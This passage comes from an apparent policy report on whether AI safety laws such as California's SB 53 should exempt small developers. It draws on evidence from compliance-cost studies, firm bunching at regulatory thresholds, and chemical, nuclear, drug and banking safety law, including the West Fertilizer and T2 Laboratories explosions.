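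In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang put the peak burden at mid-sized firms, those with around 500 employees. The share of wages these firms spent on compliance was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms. It was also 18% higher than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. If the smallest firms spent 2% of their wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend about 2.9% and large firms 2.5%.

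This pattern is weak evidence against exempting small AI developers, because exemptions help to produce it. The Regulatory Review lists three possible explanations: fixed costs, rules that vary by firm size, and uneven enforcement. Small firms may spend less partly because the law requires less of them. The method also leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants. The Cato Institute cites surveys that put such work at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a laboratory with no legal staff would probably buy much more.

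The wage bill is also an odd measure to use for a company that spends most of its money on chips. A laboratory that pays 50 employees $500,000 each has a wage bill of $25 million. Duties costing $3.1 million would equal 12% of that bill, several times the national average, but only 0.1% of the laboratory's $3 billion. The share of wages is a better guide to how much the duties would distract the staff, and the share of the $3 billion is a better guide to whether the laboratory could survive them.

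### Europe's privacy law and small competitors

The strongest evidence that regulation can drive out small competitors comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app, the paper also estimates that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

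Those numbers apply poorly to frontier AI, because an app can cost very little to launch. If a developer planned to spend $5,000 on an app and the law required $2,000 of legal advice, the cost of entry would rise by 40%. Adding $3.1 million to a $140 million training run raises its cost by about 2%. The finding about new apps is still a useful warning because it concerns products that never appeared, and a study of existing AI laboratories would miss any that investors decided not to fund.

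Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

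In this case, customers excluded lesser-known vendors. A website could get into legal trouble over how a vendor handled data, so it had a reason to stay with well-known ones. SB 53 does not make a company that buys AI services responsible for the developer's compliance, so its customers should feel less of this pressure. Where they do feel it, an exemption might not help small developers, because a cautious customer could prefer a developer that has published a safety framework to one the law excused from doing so.

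But frontier AI has so few competitors that losing even one could matter. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. A market with six equal firms scores about 1,670, and one with five scores 2,000. That 20% rise is larger than the GDPR's effect on concentration among web vendors. However, a disclosure law alone is unlikely to drive a firm out of the market.

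### Whether large laboratories want rules that exclude rivals

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Other critics have made similar accusations against OpenAI since its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing powerful models in 2023. The motive is plausible, because an incumbent that spends $3 million a year on compliance recovers that cost if weaker competition adds $3 million to its annual profits. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, that is 0.03% of revenue.

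Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which appears in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, fits this suspicion in one respect. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Complying with such a rule costs these developers little, while a newcomer has to build the same practices from scratch.

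But the letter also praised the exemption for smaller companies, which suggests that the aim was not to burden them. Anthropic also argued that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Preventing this would also serve Anthropic's interest by protecting it from rivals that spend less on safety, which could be as large as Google. The suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden smaller rivals is stronger for its own July 2025 proposal, whose spending threshold would have covered well-funded newcomers with no sales, though they are also the newcomers most able to pay.

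Most large companies have fought these laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have put heavy duties on any startup that trained a large enough model. OpenAI also fought SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in 2026. If the leading companies had seen such duties mainly as a way to keep out new competitors, more of them would probably have supported the bills.

The clearest request to put duties on small developers came in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and the two technology trade associations that wanted SB 53 to focus on model risk. One of the associations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, has Google, Amazon and Meta among its members, and they may have wanted small rivals to share the burden. But the letter also asked for lower penalties and at least 60 days to correct violations, which would have helped small developers.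 Extending the bill to startups might also have given it more opponents.

This evidence doesn't establish the companies' motives, but the cost estimates suggest that a law like SB 53 would be an ineffective way to hinder a rival with hundreds of millions of dollars. A licensing law could be much more effective, because a developer would have to wait for approval before selling anything. A laboratory that spends $150 million a month would spend $450 million during a three-month wait, about 145 times the yearly cost of the paperwork, testing and audit. Much of that money would fund work on its next model, but a pre-revenue lab would have no income during the wait, unlike a company already selling older products.

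## Whether size thresholds make firms stay small or split up

A company near a size threshold can avoid the heavier duties by staying just below it, even if it could easily afford them. It then forgoes useful growth, and the public loses the protection the duties would have given. Economists have studied this behavior for years in other industries, where thousands of firms are near a threshold.

### How economists measure bunching

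Bunching is an unusual cluster of firms just below a threshold. To look for it, economists sort firms into narrow bins by size and count the firms in each. They then estimate how many firms each bin would hold without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold. The excess mass, *B*, is the difference between the two counts, added up over the bins just below the threshold:

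*B* = sum of (observed firms − expected firms)

A hundred extra firms would be a lot among 200 and very few among 20,000, so economists divide the excess by the number of firms they would expect in one bin at the threshold:

*b* = *B* ÷ expected firms per bin

If each bin is $1 million wide, *b* is roughly how many millions of dollars the most affected firms gave up to stay below the threshold.

**Example: 151 extra observations**

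Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, studied US companies near a $75 million threshold, where a stricter audit rule begins. From 2003 to 2015, the smooth curve predicted 1,121 observations (one per company per year) between $66 million and $75 million, and the actual number was 151 higher. The curve predicted about 125 observations per $1 million bin, so *b* is 151 ÷ 125, or about 1.2. The companies that went furthest to avoid the rule therefore shrank by about $1.2 million, less than 2% of the threshold.

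A small cluster of firms just below the threshold can mean that complying costs little or that shrinking costs a lot, and the count alone doesn't show which. If being covered by a rule makes investors trust a company more, some firms may cluster just above the threshold instead.

### French companies with 49 employees

The best-known case is France, where a company with 50 employees has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow a special procedure if it lays off more than nine people for economic reasons. *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) counted companies of each size in pooled data from 1994 to 2000.

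| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7,841 | 8,916 | 9,916 | 4,140 | 3,097 | 3,130 |

Companies with 49 employees also seemed more likely to stay the same size. About 34% of them still had 49 a year later, while 17% of companies with 40 employees and 11% of those with 59 kept the same number.

Economists disagree about how much this costs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) models an economy in which better managers run larger companies, and the rules act as a tax on labor once a company passes 49 employees. Some companies that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 employees stop at 49. Companies that grow past 49 employ fewer people than they would without the tax. The paper estimates from the distribution of company sizes that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labor and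 reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP.

Gourio and Roys used similar data but found a much smaller cost. In their model, a company pays about one average annual salary the first time it reaches 50 employees, mostly to learn the rules and get organized. After that, it pays a payroll tax of only 0.04%. Removing the rules would raise output by slightly less than 0.3% if the number of companies stayed the same, and by about a tenth of that if the number could change.

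Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply that the rules would cost a company with 500 employees about 10.6 average salaries a year. Gourio and Roys's estimates imply a cost of only 0.2 average salaries a year once the company had paid the initial cost.

The results differ partly because Gourio and Roys fitted their model to companies close to the threshold, while Garicano and colleagues fitted theirs to the whole range of sizes. The tax Garicano and colleagues estimated may therefore also reflect other reasons why France has few large companies. If French wages could fall freely, the estimated loss would be 1.3% of GDP instead of 3.4%, and almost all of it would be the effort of complying rather than lost production.

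Some evidence supports the idea that compliance is a one-time cost, which would give companies that have already paid it less reason to stay small. Companies with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by 2.4 to 1 overall, but by only 1.47 to 1 among companies that had previously had more than 55. Garicano and colleagues object that even companies recently above the threshold were unusually likely to stay at 49, which a purely one-time cost would not explain.

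Gourio and Roys also tested what would happen if the rules applied to every French company. Output would fall by 2.5% and the number of companies by nearly 8%, so they concluded that exempting small companies was "perhaps not such a bad policy". This is good evidence for an exemption when a rule would otherwise cover thousands of shops and workshops, but weak evidence for exempting a frontier laboratory, because one extra salary hardly matters to it.

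### Companies that only report being small

Many of the French companies that reported 49 employees may have had a different number. The count comes from company tax returns, where a wrong headcount carries no tax penalty. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each company's headcount from payroll records, where mistakes can lead to heavy fines, and found that the cluster at 49 disappeared.

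Comparing the two numbers for each company showed that the share reporting too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, and those with 51 to leave out two, so that both reported 49.

Reporting a false headcount also seems to have helped companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies with one jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *reported* headcount passed 49. Unions and employees could look up that number online, while the legal headcount was hard to calculate and not public. Cost estimates based on the assumption that every company above the threshold obeys the rules may therefore include compliance costs that many companies never had.

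Garicano and colleagues doubted that cheating could explain much of their result. They pointed out that France had about one inspector for every 100 companies with at least ten employees, and that annual hours per worker rose by around 3.6% just below the threshold, as if companies were using overtime to avoid hiring. The comparison by Askenazy and colleagues is more convincing about headcounts because it checks the same company against two records, but the extra hours suggest that some companies did limit their hiring.

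Splitting a business into smaller companies explains only part of the French pattern. Garicano and colleagues found the cluster just below the threshold among independent companies as well as subsidiaries. When they counted employees by corporate group instead of by company, the break in the size distribution was less pronounced, which could mean that some owners had divided their businesses. Most of the French rules applied to each company separately, so dividing a business could help its owner avoid them.

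The misreporting of headcount is probably the most useful French finding for AI law. California has no state register, so each developer decides for itself which tier it belongs to. Lying about revenue is riskier than lying about headcount on a French tax return, because revenue affects taxes and investors rely on it. But outsiders can rarely check a private laboratory's revenue. If developers had to send the state an annual revenue statement signed by an executive, false figures would be easier to punish.

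### US companies and the $75 million threshold

The American evidence concerns public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required managers to assess their company's financial controls and outside auditors to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million of public float, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

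Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies below the threshold with similar companies that already had to comply, before and after the law. After the law, the gap between the two groups in their chance of staying below $75 million grew by 8.5 percentage points. Exempt companies paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Those closest to the threshold cut investment by 3.3% of their assets compared with smaller exempt companies.

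Some of the methods relied on timing. The government measured public float on one day a year, the last trading day of the second quarter. Exempt companies tended to announce more bad news and report lower earnings in that quarter, which would lower their share price on the measurement day.

Dharmapala's broader data, covering 1993 to 2015, show no bunching before the law and a modest amount afterward, nearly all of it between 2003 and 2009.

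Staying below the threshold saves money. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that companies' audit costs generally rose when they lost the exemption. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median US public company, based on how companies bunch at three thresholds. The Cato Institute lists these as $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of public float.

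That percentage would be far too high for a frontier laboratory. Applied to Safe Superintelligence's April 2025 valuation of $32 billion, it gives $1.3 billion, about 400 times the $3.1 million that paperwork, testing and an audit might cost a laboratory in a year. Laws on public companies impose different duties, and partly fixed costs are a smaller share of a more valuable company's worth.

### Banks near the Dodd-Frank thresholds

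The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put heavier rules on US banks with at least $10 billion in assets and even stricter ones on those with at least $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) found that banks bunched below these thresholds, and inferred regulatory costs that were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. That gap is a reason to be cautious about AI developers' predictions of what a safety law would cost them.

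A bank close to the $10 billion threshold can instead buy a competitor and spread the new costs over a much larger business. Similarly, a small AI laboratory might sell itself to a company that already has compliance staff. The laboratory would then be subject to the full duties, but there would be one fewer independent competitor.

### How much revenue a laboratory would give up

A developer that cares only about money will give up sales to stay below a threshold if the profit on those sales is less than the cost of the duties. If the duties cost *C* a year and the developer keeps a share *m* of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would give up at most *C/m* in sales a year.

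If compliance costs $3.1 million a year and each extra dollar of revenue brings 50 cents of profit, a developer needs $6.2 million in extra revenue to cover the cost. Only a developer that expected revenue between $500 million and $506.2 million would have a reason to stay under $500 million. The range is probably narrower under SB 53, which does not require the audit included in the $3.1 million.

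A laboratory whose sales grow tenfold in a year is very unlikely to end up in that range. Its investors would also object if it slowed down to avoid a $3 million cost. Many of the French companies, by contrast, grew by one or two employees at a time, if at all.

Secrecy could be a stronger motive than cost. If it were worth $50 million a year to a laboratory to keep its safety framework and internal risks private, then by the same formula it might give up as much as $100 million in sales to stay below the threshold. But its investors would also have to accept the lost sales.

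A company could also move a sale from December to January, much as the US companies timed their bad news. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer heading for $510 million could postpone $15 million of work by a few weeks and stay in the lower tier for another year. It would have to delay the service itself, not just the bill, because accounting rules generally count revenue when a company provides the service. Delaying sales would be less useful under the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, which uses a 36-month total updated every month. A delay of a few weeks would postpone the heavier duties by only a month or so.

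### Licensing, separate companies and shorter training runs

A laboratory can stay below a revenue threshold without giving up customers if another company sells access to its model. Suppose a cloud company sells $2 billion of access and pays the laboratory $450 million. If neither company controls the other, the laboratory is below SB 53's threshold. The cloud company is not a frontier developer because it did not train the model. The two companies might well choose this arrangement for ordinary business reasons, and the laboratory would still be below the threshold.

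The threshold may also affect which companies train models. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with annual sales above $500 million. Any of these companies would face the full duties as soon as it trained its own frontier model, so each has a small extra reason to license one instead.

It is harder for a firm to avoid a size threshold by putting the training in a separate company. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a large technology company can't escape the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. Whether a company counts as an affiliate depends on the definition of control. American banking law treats a company as controlling a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares. A similar rule in AI law would count the revenue of a backer with 40% of the votes, even if nobody could show that the backer ran the laboratory.

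The statute does not clearly apply the same principle to computing. It defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person" used, without mentioning affiliates. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continued training it with 6 × 10^25 more, they might argue that neither is a frontier developer. A court could reject this obvious maneuver, but amending the statute to add affiliates' computing together would remove the doubt.

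The compute threshold is also the easiest for a developer to stay below. A laboratory planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and avoid every duty that depends on having a frontier model. The model would be only slightly worse, and the laboratory would save about $7 million in chip rental at the prices used earlier. But the laboratory would have to leave room for later fine-tuning, which counts toward the total.

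Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers could also exploit unclear counting rules. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version, a developer close to the threshold would prefer not to count the lost work. Regulators might then have to audit training records, which would be expensive for both sides. Leaving out lost work would do little for developers at the frontier, who would have to give up most of their computing to get below 10^26. It would mainly help developers slightly above the threshold, whose models are more likely to be behind the leaders.

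### Signs of avoidance since January 2026

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no developer is widely known to have delayed sales, split up or shortened a training run to avoid it. Safe Superintelligence has stayed below the revenue threshold, but it had announced its single-product plan in June 2024, more than a year before lawmakers added a revenue test to the bill.

It is also too early to expect much evidence. A developer's tier in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, and the governor did not sign the law until late September 2025. Developers' first full calendar year to adjust their sales is 2026, which is not over yet, and revenue from that year will not affect their tier until January 2027.

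Looking for bunching just below a size threshold will not reveal much about whether AI developers stay small or split up to avoid the rules, because there are too few developers. Dharmapala had 21,848 observations of companies with public float between $50 million and $150 million, while perhaps 11 developers in the world have trained a model above 10^26 operations. A regulator would have to look at individual contracts, ownership and training records instead.

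### A sharp line or rising duties

Under a single threshold, one extra dollar of revenue can trigger the full $3.1 million in costs. A legislature could instead make the costs rise gradually. If they rose steadily from zero at $250 million of revenue to $3.1 million at $750 million, each extra $1 million of sales would add $6,200 in costs. A developer that made $500,000 of profit on that extra $1 million would have no reason to turn the sales down.

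Safety duties don't divide that neatly, since an audit can't be scaled to an exact percentage. A legislature would more likely introduce them in steps. The table uses the earlier cost estimates and the same profit of 50 cents per extra dollar.

| Duties that begin | Yearly cost | Most revenue worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| All of them at $500 million | $3.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Framework and reports at $100 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
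| Extra testing at $250 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Audit at $500 million | $1 million | $2 million |

The three steps together create the same $6.2 million range in which a developer might hold back, but no developer would give up more than $3 million. If the same number of developers approached each threshold, the steps would reduce total lost sales by about 60%. But the state would have to check three thresholds instead of one, and developers could dispute their revenue at each one.

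Another way to soften a threshold is to give companies time to comply after they cross it. Under the rules in force until 2019, a French company had a year to comply once it had exceeded 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years. This is reasonable for a factory that hires a few extra people for a busy season. But a frontier laboratory's sales and computing could grow tenfold in that year, so a long grace period would exempt it while its models were improving fastest.

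A separate, lower threshold for leaving the heavier tier is more useful. From December 2005, a US company that had passed $75 million of public float had to fall below $50 million to regain its exemption. Gao and colleagues therefore expected companies already above $75 million to pay little attention to that threshold. California could similarly keep a developer in the upper tier until its revenue had stayed below $300 million for two years. This rule would not affect developers whose revenue had never reached $500 million.

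Duties that increase gradually with revenue have the same limitation. Basing the increases on AI spending would cover a laboratory with no sales, although a company could still move spending to a partner it did not control. For precautions that every frontier developer needs, such as protecting model weights, the simplest way to stop firms from avoiding them by staying small or splitting up is to have no size threshold.

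## How chemical, nuclear and drug safety law treat small firms

In several industries besides AI, a small company can own something capable of killing many people. Lawmakers in these fields usually start from a threshold based on the hazard itself, such as the quantity of a chemical on a site. A firm's size mostly affects its fees, deadlines and the help it gets. There are exceptions, and accidents at two small American companies show that hazard-based rules can have serious gaps.

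### Chemicals

Two US rules cover sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces one to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the other to protect people nearby. OSHA's process safety rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) applies to processes that involve a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity. With some exceptions, it also covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

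More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets the threshold at 100 pounds for phosgene, 1,500 for chlorine and 10,000 for anhydrous ammonia. EPA's list, in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances and sets the chlorine threshold at 2,500 pounds. None of these thresholds depends on a company's revenue or number of employees.

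The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, puts sites in a lower or an upper tier according to the quantity of each substance they hold. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 metric tons and the upper tier at 25.

**Example: chlorine in one-ton containers**

Water-treatment plants often buy chlorine in steel containers that hold 2,000 pounds, or about 0.9 metric tons. The table assumes that a site keeps all its containers close enough together to count as one process.

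| Containers on site | Chlorine | OSHA rule | EPA rule | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 pounds | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 | 4,000 pounds | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 12 | 24,000 pounds | Covered | Covered | Lower tier |
| 28 | 56,000 pounds | Covered | Covered | Upper tier |

These results are the same for a family business and a multinational. But the European threshold is almost 15 times OSHA's, so regulators who agree on what to measure can still set very different thresholds for when duties begin.

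A lower-tier site in Europe must tell the authorities what it holds, and must write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also have emergency plans and produce a safety report showing that it has identified possible major accidents and acted to prevent them. The authorities can forbid an upper-tier site to operate. According to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

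These duties do not wait for sales. The operator of a new site must notify the authorities a reasonable time before construction or operation begins, and must count the chemicals it expects to hold. It also can't escape by holding a little less than the threshold of several similar substances. For each one, the operator divides the quantity on site, *q*, by the threshold, *Q*, and adds up the results:

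*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1

The lower-tier threshold is 10 metric tons for chlorine and 20 for bromine. A site with 6 metric tons of chlorine and 10 of bromine is below both thresholds, but it is in the lower tier because its fractions of them add up to more than 1 (6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1).

The directive does make some allowance for small organizations. A site's safety management system must be proportionate to its hazards and to "the complexity of the organisation", so a firm with ten employees can have simpler procedures than an oil refinery.

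EPA also scales its requirements to the danger. The lightest of its three programs covers processes whose worst possible release would not reach any home, school or other public place, and that have caused no serious harm outside the site in five years. The heaviest covers most processes in ten listed industries, as well as those under OSHA's process safety rule. Some exemptions depend on how a company uses a chemical. Farmers can hold ammonia as fertilizer without following the EPA rule. Chemicals in a supervised laboratory don't count toward the thresholds unless the work reaches the scale of a pilot plant.

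### Nuclear material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses radioactive material by type and amount. For the material that could go into a nuclear bomb, its strictest security category begins at 5,000 grams under this formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20%. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5, so a company with 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium has a total of 5,500. That puts it in the strictest category regardless of the company's size.

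Many holders of less dangerous material are small. Firms that inspect welds use iridium-192, whose radiation can show cracks inside metal. These sources commonly have a strength of 3.7 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity), more than four times the 0.8-terabecquerel threshold for the NRC's stricter security rules. A two-person firm with such a source must therefore investigate the background of anyone with unescorted access, detect intruders and coordinate with the local police.

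The NRC charges small firms a lower annual license fee but still requires them to secure their radioactive sources. In recent years, it has capped the fee at around $5,000 for a service company with average receipts below about $8 million, and at around $1,000 if receipts are below about $555,000.

Reactor regulators have traditionally scrutinized applicants with limited resources more closely. The NRC has long required applicants other than electric utilities to show that they have, or can get, enough money to build and run a reactor safely. This requirement treats a shortage of money as a possible source of danger, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind a revenue exemption. Some details may change because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations.

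### New drugs

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that the drug is safe and that there is substantial evidence it works. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a company killed more than 100 people by selling a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, which it had not tested for toxicity. Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962. Neither requirement has an exception for small companies.

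The duties begin long before a company sells anything. It generally needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, and the agency can stop a trial it considers unsafe. Many biotechnology companies have no product on the market at this stage, so financially they are much like an AI lab with no revenue yet.

Small drug companies can get relief from fees. The FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2026. It can waive this fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market. The company still has to pay for the trials, which usually cost far more than the fee.

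Pharmacies are a partial exception. A pharmacist can mix a medicine for a particular patient without proving its safety and effectiveness to the FDA. This exemption depends on the activity rather than the firm's size, but it mainly helps small businesses. The New England Compounding Center claimed it while making drugs in bulk, and in 2012 its contaminated steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed more than 60 people. In response, Congress created a separate category in 2013 for pharmacies that make drugs in bulk, with FDA inspections and manufacturing standards.

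### Small employers and small farms

US workplace and food safety laws exempt small firms more directly. Since the 1970s, Congress has barred OSHA from spending its budget on routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. OSHA can still respond to complaints, deaths and imminent dangers at these employers. It cannot spend money on any enforcement at farms with ten or fewer workers and no temporary labor camp.

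The safety standards still apply to most of these employers. But limiting inspections can have nearly the same effect as an exemption, because a standard that nobody checks may not change employers' behavior much. OSHA also reduces fines for the smallest employers by as much as 70%, which further weakens their incentive to comply.

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 goes further by exempting some small farms from all or most of its produce safety rule. Farms that sell no more than about $25,000 of produce a year, adjusted for inflation, are fully exempt. A farm with less than $500,000 in food sales, also adjusted, is exempt from most of the rule if it sells mainly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. The FDA can withdraw this second exemption if it links the farm to a disease outbreak. Smaller farms that the rule covered had up to two extra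 years to comply.

These exemptions are easier to defend than one for frontier AI developers, because the harm is more closely tied to the size of the business. An accident at a small workshop usually hurts a few workers, and a small farm that sells locally can make only a limited number of people ill. Bradford's analysis of fixed compliance costs supports an exemption in such cases.

A low injury rate in an industry is a weaker reason to exempt a small workplace that holds something very dangerous. Injury rates mostly reflect cuts, falls and strained backs, so an industry can have few injuries for years and still have a small chance of an explosion that kills people outside the site.

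### Why bank rules depend on size

Banking law imposes extra duties on large banks because their size is part of the hazard. If a bank with $500 million in assets fails, the government can usually sell it to another bank over a weekend, with little effect on the rest of the economy. A bank with $2 trillion in assets owes money to many other financial companies. If it has to sell its investments quickly, it also pushes down the price of similar investments that other banks hold, which can weaken those banks.

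Governments are also more likely to rescue a bank whose failure would do this much damage. Lenders who expect the government to protect them have less reason to avoid a reckless bank, so it can borrow too cheaply. Extra rules for large banks are partly meant to correct this.

Total assets are only a rough measure of these dangers. International regulators score the largest banks on size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard they would be to replace. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold at which the strictest US rules automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion at the end of 2022. When it failed in March 2023, the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

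Banks also adjust their size to stay below such thresholds, but a bank that stays smaller is less dangerous to the financial system, while a frontier developer that holds down its sales does not make its model less capable. Small banks must also follow basic safety rules, including holding capital and undergoing regular examinations.

| Field | What triggers the main duties | What changes for a small firm |
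|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, US | Substance and quantity in a process | Little in the main safety rules |
| Chemicals, EU | Substance and quantity on site | Simpler management system |
| Nuclear material, US | Type and amount of material | Lower annual fees |
| New drugs, US | Testing or selling a new drug | No fee for a first application |
| Workplaces, US | Employing workers | Fewer inspections and lower fines |
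| Produce, US | Growing certain crops for sale | Partial or full exemption |
| Banks, US | Taking insured deposits, with more duties as assets grow | Fewer duties |

In the first four rows, the danger determines the safety duty, and the firm's size changes only how it meets that duty or what it pays. Workplace and food safety law depart from this pattern where a small firm can usually do only limited damage. Frontier AI is more like chemicals, nuclear material and drugs.

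### West Fertilizer and the retail exemption

West Fertilizer Company stored and sold farm supplies in West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people. On April 17, 2013, a fire in its wooden fertilizer building set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents (*West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, 2016).

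Neither OSHA's process safety list nor EPA's risk management list included ammonium nitrate. Both lists included anhydrous ammonia, with a threshold of 10,000 pounds, and the company had 34,000 pounds of it. But the company was exempt from the process safety rule because OSHA treated it as a retailer.

OSHA's rule exempted retail facilities without defining them. The agency first described retailers as selling chemicals in small packages, and gave gasoline stations as an example. It later counted any facility that earned more than half its income from selling hazardous chemicals directly to end users. West Fertilizer sold mainly to farmers, so it was exempt even though it held tons of ammonia.

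Like SB 53's revenue threshold, this test made safety duties depend on the company's income, although the source of that income had no effect on what would happen if the ammonia leaked.

Without the exemption, West Fertilizer would have had to analyze the hazards of its ammonia storage, including what stood near the tanks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought this would probably have drawn the company's attention to the ammonium nitrate nearby, and might have led it to learn that the chemical could explode. This is plausible but uncertain, because EPA's middle program level already required the company to review the hazards of its ammonia, and that requirement did not prevent the disaster.

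Another OSHA rule did cover ammonium nitrate storage, but the agency rarely enforced it. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) reports that OSHA issued 24 citations to the company after the explosion, for problems such as poor ventilation and a lack of fire-resistant construction. Inspectors could have found these problems earlier, so the failure was partly due to weak enforcement rather than gaps in coverage.

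The company also had only $1 million of insurance against about $230 million in insurance-related losses, and it filed for bankruptcy after the explosion. One insurer had dropped it a few years earlier for failing to fix safety problems, and the next does not appear to have inspected the site. The company was close to Shavell's case of a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes, and private insurance did little to make up for the missing safety rules.

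OSHA narrowed its interpretation of "retailer" in July 2015, which the fertilizer industry estimated would bring more than 3,800 facilities under the process safety rule. A federal appeals court threw out the change in 2016 because OSHA had skipped the required public rulemaking. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had urged OSHA to consider adding ammonium nitrate to its list. IEN's *West Report OK'd, Stricter Ammonium Nitrate Standards Urged* reports that the board also wanted EPA to require risk management plans for sites with large amounts of the chemical. EPA's list still did not include it in June 2026.

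European law might not have done better, because Seveso III's lower tier begins at 1,250 metric tons for ordinary fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, more than 40 times the amount that exploded. West Fertilizer had at most 160 tons (about 145 metric tons), counting a loaded railcar. The threshold is 10 metric tons for fertilizer that fails a detonation test, so coverage would have depended on whether the company's stock passed. An AI rule that replaced a revenue threshold with a hazard-based one could still miss dangerous models if the threshold were set too high.

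### T2 Laboratories and an unrecognized hazard

T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees. On December 19, 2007, its reactor exploded while the company was making a gasoline additive. The blast killed four employees, including one of the owners, and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at nearby businesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) estimated that the explosion was as powerful as 1,400 pounds of TNT.

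The process depended on cooling the reactor at the right time, and T2 had no backup for its cooling system. When the system failed, the mixture became hot enough to start a second, much more violent reaction. T2 had chosen a pressure relief device that opened at 400 pounds per square inch. One set at 75 would probably have released enough heat and vapor to prevent the second reaction.

T2's owners did not know this reaction was possible. Their process came mainly from patents, which described the chemistry but not its hazards, and the Board found no published information on how the process could run out of control. One owner, a chemist, had tested it in a one-liter glass reactor at temperatures up to 380°F, about 10 degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction began.

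Three of T2's first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly, and each time the company changed the recipe without finding the cause. It later made its batches a third larger and left no record of any new safety analysis. The small glass reactor had not needed cooling, but a larger batch produces more heat and loses it less easily.

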